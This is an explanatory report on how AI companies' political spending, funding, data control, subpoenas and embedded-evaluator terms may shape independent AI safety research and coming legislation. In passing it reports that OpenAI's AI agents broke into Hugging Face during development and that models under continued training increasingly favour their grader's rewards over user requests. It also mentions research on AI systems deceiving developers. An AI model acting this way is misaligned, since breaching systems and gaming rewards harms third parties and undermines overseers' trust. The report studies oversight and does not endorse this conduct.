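Members' votes in 2027, particularly those of the House Democrats who supported the GENIUS Act, will test whether fear drove their earlier support. If it did, some should now feel free to oppose the industry's next bill. If they voted from conviction or to please wealthy constituents, they should keep voting with the industry.

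### The next Congress

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which will probably matter more to crypto than anything Fairshake's spending achieved. Warren is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, and a chair decides which bills get a hearing. In March, Noosphere's *The Crypto Industry's Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs* (2026) warned that a Democratic House would be far less likely to help an industry that had spent millions trying to defeat Democrats. The industry can still ask regulators for much of what it wants while Trump is president. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that the Clarity Act was meant to set rules for the crypto sector for the first time. Companies want those rules in a statute because the next administration could reverse an agency's decision.

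On AI, Kovacevich expected a Democratic Congress to work on bipartisan regulation whatever the super PACs did. Any such law would need 60 votes in the Senate, including some Republicans, and Trump would have to sign it or Congress override him. The most likely bargain is still federal safety rules in exchange for some limit on state laws. Both AI networks have said they could accept a deal broadly like that.

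The companies will then argue over details such as which developers the law covers, who audits them, and which state laws survive. Voters won't follow most of this, and lobbyists are most effective when few others read the draft. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $1.02 million.

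## What happens to independent safety research

Legislators writing AI laws need to know how dangerous the technology is, but much of the relevant research depends on companies for money, data or access. No published study appears to show that spending by super PACs or their nonprofits has changed what safety researchers study or conclude. This is unsurprising, since super PACs don't fund laboratories and the AI industry's super PAC networks are little more than a year old.

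The evidence on other routes is uneven. Studies in medicine have measured well how sponsorship shifts results. Studies in computer science have counted how many researchers have company ties, but there is much less evidence on the effects of those ties. The evidence on data, access and legal pressure comes from rules, contracts and disputes, which show what companies can do more clearly than they show the effects.

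Political money could still affect research by influencing legislation. If it helps defeat a rule that would open company records to outsiders, researchers will continue to need the companies' permission to see those records. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

### What sponsorship does to results

The tobacco industry is the standard comparison. In January 1954, American cigarette makers responded to new evidence linking smoking to lung cancer with a newspaper advertisement promising to pay for independent research, and they set up a committee to fund it. The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, gave out roughly $300 million before a legal settlement with the states closed it in the late 1990s. Much of the money went to respectable scientists whose work on the basic biology of disease had little bearing on whether cigarettes kill. In 2006 a federal judge,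 Gladys Kessler, found that the council had been part of a decades-long fraud on the public.

The council didn't need its scientists to lie or to doubt that smoking was harmful. Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues surveyed them for a 1991 paper and found that most of those who replied believed smoking caused serious disease. An industry can shape a field by choosing which scientists to fund, a mechanism philosophers of science call industrial selection. Suppose half the scientists in a field study a product, half study other causes of the same illness, and the industry funds only those studying other causes. The funded scientists will hire more students and publish more papers. Nobody has changed their mind or faked a result, but a smaller share of the literature is now about the product.

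*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes the same strategy in other industries. Coca-Cola paid for research on inactivity, a real cause of obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos, a real cause of lung cancer.

The best measurement of how sponsorship affects research findings comes from studies of drugs and medical devices. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%). They were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). If 60% of independent studies reported that a drug worked, about 76% of sponsored ones would.

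The sponsored studies were no worse on standard checks of method, and they were better at keeping participants from knowing who got the real treatment. A careful reader of one sponsored study would therefore usually find nothing wrong with it. Part of the gap in results may have an innocent explanation, because companies have good reason to run expensive trials only of drugs they expect to work.

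The gap was far bigger in tobacco research. Barnes and Bero (1998) looked at 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had tobacco industry ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues show how choices in a study's design can tilt its conclusion without any misconduct. Meta researchers used a loose standard of statistical significance (p < 0.1) when measuring the benefits of Facebook for well-being. A later collaboration on the 2020 election used stricter tests that corrected for the number of outcomes examined. It found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, a result that passed the ordinary test (p = 0.015) but failed the corrected one (p = 0.076). Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, but a company can be strict about harms and lenient about benefits, and each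 paper will look reasonable by itself.

### How much AI research has company ties

Published figures range from a tenth of papers to half, mostly because they count different things.

| Research | What counts as a tie | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 295 social media papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals | An author had recent funding from, joint work with or a job at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft | 49% |
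| Research on language processing, 2000–2024 | A conflict of interest, such as an author's industry affiliation | About 33% |
| Papers at ten leading AI conferences, 2018–2022 | The paper acknowledges company funding | 10% |

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) gives the lowest figure. It is a minimum because it counts only the funding that authors acknowledge. The data also stop in 2022, before most of the current boom. Public and nonprofit bodies funded about half of the papers, five times as many as companies did. But 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. The middle figure comes from *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), which is careful not to call a conflict of interest a problem in itself.

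The highest figure is for social media research, which has had longer to develop these ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked each author's record against public data. Only 20% of the papers disclosed a tie anywhere in the text. Of the 227 that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had an editor with recent company ties, and none of the published papers mentioned those ties.

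The study's definition of a tie is broad enough that a paper about Facebook counts if just one of its ten authors has a Microsoft grant. The researchers rightly argue that a rival's money is also relevant, but this means the 49% figure measures exposure to company money and is only weak evidence of control by it. Most of the authors studied had no tie, and 10% of them accounted for 79% of the support. Two of the researchers disclose small benefits from Google and Meta themselves, which shows how hard it is to avoid industry ties in this field.

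Company ties were common in research on why users share false news and rare in research on how the platforms work. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if researchers who study users needed the companies' data more. The study can't separate the two explanations.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar lean in AI safety research. Companies concentrate on work done before release, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended, and give less attention to problems after release, such as bias. But someone who worries mainly about catastrophic failures would want companies to do exactly that, so the lean isn't obviously towards questions that companies find comfortable. Nobody seems to have compared the conclusions of company-tied and independent AI safety papers on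 the same question, as the Cochrane review did for drugs.

### Asking for more evidence

A company can also leave the research alone and argue that there isn't enough of it yet. Casper and colleagues call this the "deny and delay" playbook, and trace it through the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, industries funded doubtful science and then cited the resulting uncertainty as a reason to wait.

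*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen academics, argued that strong AI rules should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the seventeen, including a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had industry roles that the article did not disclose. The article's website later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not list the affiliations.

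The authors should have disclosed those roles. Their argument can still be sound, and twelve of the seventeen aren't accused of anything. The authors also called for incident reporting and a registry, and asked policymakers to look into transparency requirements. Casper and colleagues want governments to require such measures now, so the two camps are closer than the tobacco comparison suggests.

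The serious reply to Casper and colleagues is that rules can also do harm by arriving too early. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, argues this about self-driving cars. It compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly all of the futures modelled, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. Waymo's record so far has strengthened this argument. A rule that kept its cars off the road until they were nearly perfect would probably have led to more injuries.

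Casper and colleagues answer by separating rules about what companies may build from rules about process, such as record-keeping and incident reporting. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone the first kind, but not the second, because the second kind produces the evidence. This distinction suits the RAND result well, since Kalra and Groves's policy works only if somebody can tell when the cars have become 10% safer, and that takes crash and mileage data.

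The distinction understates the possible drawbacks of disclosure. Incident counts are easy to misuse, as the headlines about Waymo's crashes "tripling" in Los Angeles showed, and detailed reports can help competitors. Those are reasons to design the reports carefully, but they hardly justify having no reports.

### Who holds the crash data

In 2020, PAVE and the IIHS argued over crashes that human drivers had caused years earlier, because outsiders had no comparable data on driverless cars. That changed in June 2021, when NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. Without the order, the IIHS could not have compared Waymo with human drivers.

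A company can still shape what the regulator learns. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

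In June 2025, NHTSA loosened the order:

- Companies have five days to report a serious crash. They previously had one.
- Crashes of driverless cars that cause less than $1,000 of property damage generally no longer count.
- A crash with driver assistance engaged no longer needs a report merely because a vehicle was towed.

The agency said it wanted to remove unnecessary burdens and focus on the information that matters for safety. This is reasonable for driverless cars. Most of the crashes in the IIHS study were too minor for anyone to call the police, so many of the reports the threshold removes are about scraped bumpers. The change for driver assistance probably loses more useful information, because crashes that require a tow truck are informative and far more people own cars with driver assistance than ride in robotaxis.

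This is also the closest case to a direct link between political spending and safety data. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024. That December, Reuters reported that Trump's transition team had a recommendation to scrap the crash-reporting requirement, which Tesla disliked. But the new administration kept the order, and the trade association for most other large carmakers had also called it burdensome. Tesla also had a fair complaint, because its cars transmit crash data automatically, so it reported crashes that rivals might never hear about. The episode is consistent with political influence, but also with an agency trimming a rule that much of the industry found burdensome.

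Even before the changes, the order required companies to report crashes but not miles driven. This is its largest gap, and it is why the crash rates of Cruise and Zoox are unknown. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, but a company with a worse crash rate would be unlikely to do so.

### Terms for outside evaluators

AI companies control even more of what outsiders can see than car companies do, because an outsider can at least see a robotaxi in the street. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses too much. Its main example is an attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The behaviour arose well before there was a final version, so testing that version couldn't have caught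 it. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, was seeking the kind of access it recommended, but its point about timing still holds.

After that attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside the company. The terms differ a good deal.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | Remote use of one model, including its raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
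| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can say that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six staff for four months, within agreed limits | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays; Apollo can explain its limits publicly |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Staff on site for six weeks, reviewing tests of model behaviour | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

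METR is a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI models can do. METR (2026) disclosed the requirement for OpenAI's approval at the top of its June evaluation, so readers at least knew about it. An evaluator who needs approval from a company's legal department can still publish bad news, but will know in advance which sentences are likely to draw objections.

The arrangement announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is much better. METR's staff work in the company's offices with its equipment, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company can't block their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasizes the power to redact more, which mattered within weeks.

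METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, calling it "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, because rivals could use details of how Anthropic speeds up its research. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is where a second outside opinion would be most useful.

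METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, whereas a company trying to hide something would have preferred to keep the confidentiality agreement itself secret.

Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the programme described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. It covers Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal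 Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which will probably make engineers hesitate to contact Apollo about safety concerns.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems right that people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, and that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits as essential to the deal, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions its staff will work under.

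An evaluator's independence depends on money as well as access. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it. Yet one of its evaluators is Accenture, a consulting firm that sells services built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire, which assesses its competitor OpenAI. Neither tie proves bias, and Goodfire's incentive would be to find too many problems with OpenAI's models.

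All of these arrangements are voluntary, and either company could let them lapse. The audits in the bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would make access a legal duty. Whether such a clause survives the next Congress will probably matter more to safety research than any grant, and lobbyists for both AI networks will be trying to influence it.

### Subpoenas and other pressure

In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner with a subpoena from OpenAI. In it, OpenAI requested private messages about California's AI safety bill, SB 53, including messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. NBC News found at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas, all of them critics of the company. One was The Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, said the subpoena had made it harder to get insurance.

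OpenAI was then defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk over its plan to restructure. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode and whether the critics were coordinating with Musk. He said subpoenas were a normal part of litigation.

That explanation is reasonable for OpenAI's interest in Encode's funding. A company sued by a billionaire competitor is entitled to ask whether he is paying for the groups that back him in court. The explanation accounts less well for why OpenAI wanted messages about a state bill that had little to do with the lawsuit, or why it subpoenaed The Midas Project, which said it had no connection with Musk. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great.

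OpenAI's subpoenas mostly targeted advocacy groups, so their effect on research is indirect. A $50,000 legal bill is trivial for OpenAI, but it could use up half a researcher's salary at a small nonprofit. Researchers elsewhere may also put less in writing or avoid certain subjects, and there would be no record of it. But Encode kept campaigning, and the subpoenas brought its cause a lot of sympathetic coverage.

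Other campaigns attack the reputations of critics and their funders. In the same month, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *The Closing Window* (2026) mentions one documented case of an AI company apparently funding an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting its critics. Asking who pays for safety research is fair, and Sacks did it under his own name, whereas a fake news site deceives its readers about what they are reading.

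### Company money and philanthropic money

Companies also pay for work that makes them look bad. In 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling very capable AI, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, provided part of the money. That year Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in a safety research fund of just over $10 million. Each fund was less than half the $25 million that Greg and Anna Brockman gave to Leading the Future.

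Some of the resulting research is unflattering. Apollo and OpenAI jointly found that, as one form of training continues, models increasingly favour what their automated grader rewards over what the user asked for. OpenAI helped publish this, which a company trying to bury bad news would not have done. The optimistic reading is that AI companies, unlike cigarette makers, need to control their own products, so they have a commercial reason to find these faults. That reason is weaker for harms that fall on other people, which may be why bias and similar problems get less corporate attention.

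Philanthropic donors have agendas too. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest donor to AI safety research. It distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and its grants lean towards catastrophic risks. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said this drew attention away from present harms such as discrimination.

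Industrial selection works just as well for a foundation as for a company. If Coefficient Giving funds people who already think AI could be catastrophic, those people will publish more, and legislators will hear from them more often. Foundations generally don't sell the product, which is an important difference, but it is smaller than usual here because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and Coefficient Giving has funded Apollo Research, which now assesses Anthropic's main competitor.

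A mix of funders with different interests is probably the best protection for independent safety research. The car insurers that fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) profit when there are fewer crashes of any kind, and have no reason to favor or attack Waymo. AI has no equivalent yet, but insurers that had to pay for damage done by AI systems would have a similar motive to find out how often it happens.

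### Researchers who join campaigns

Whether researchers lose standing as neutral experts when they enter politics seems to depend on what they do. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans statements by a fictional climate scientist. His credibility did not fall when he argued for action on climate change, only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Supporting a candidate is riskier. Zhang (2023) told some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less and asked for fewer of its articles on Covid vaccines, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed.

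Neither experiment was about AI, where the parties are less clearly divided. Public First has backed both Republicans and Democrats, so giving to its super PAC identifies a researcher with one side of the argument over regulation, and to some extent with Anthropic, but not with a party. An opponent could find the gift in the super PAC's filings in minutes.

Political campaigns can use a researcher's work even if the researcher stays out of them. Soon after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Alex Bores and Nathan Calvin called for new rules on AI that builds its own successors. METR hadn't asked for that, and a politician's approval doesn't make its findings less reliable. But if one side regularly uses an evaluator's reports to support its arguments, the evaluator will have a harder time convincing the other side, even if every report is right.

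Political donations are a more practical problem for people who assess companies from the inside. If someone gave to Public First's super PAC and then assessed OpenAI's safety, their judgement could look political. The same is true of a donor to Leading the Future who assessed Anthropic's safety. OpenAI's protocol for its assessors covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Donations to either network belong in those disclosures alongside shares and past jobs.
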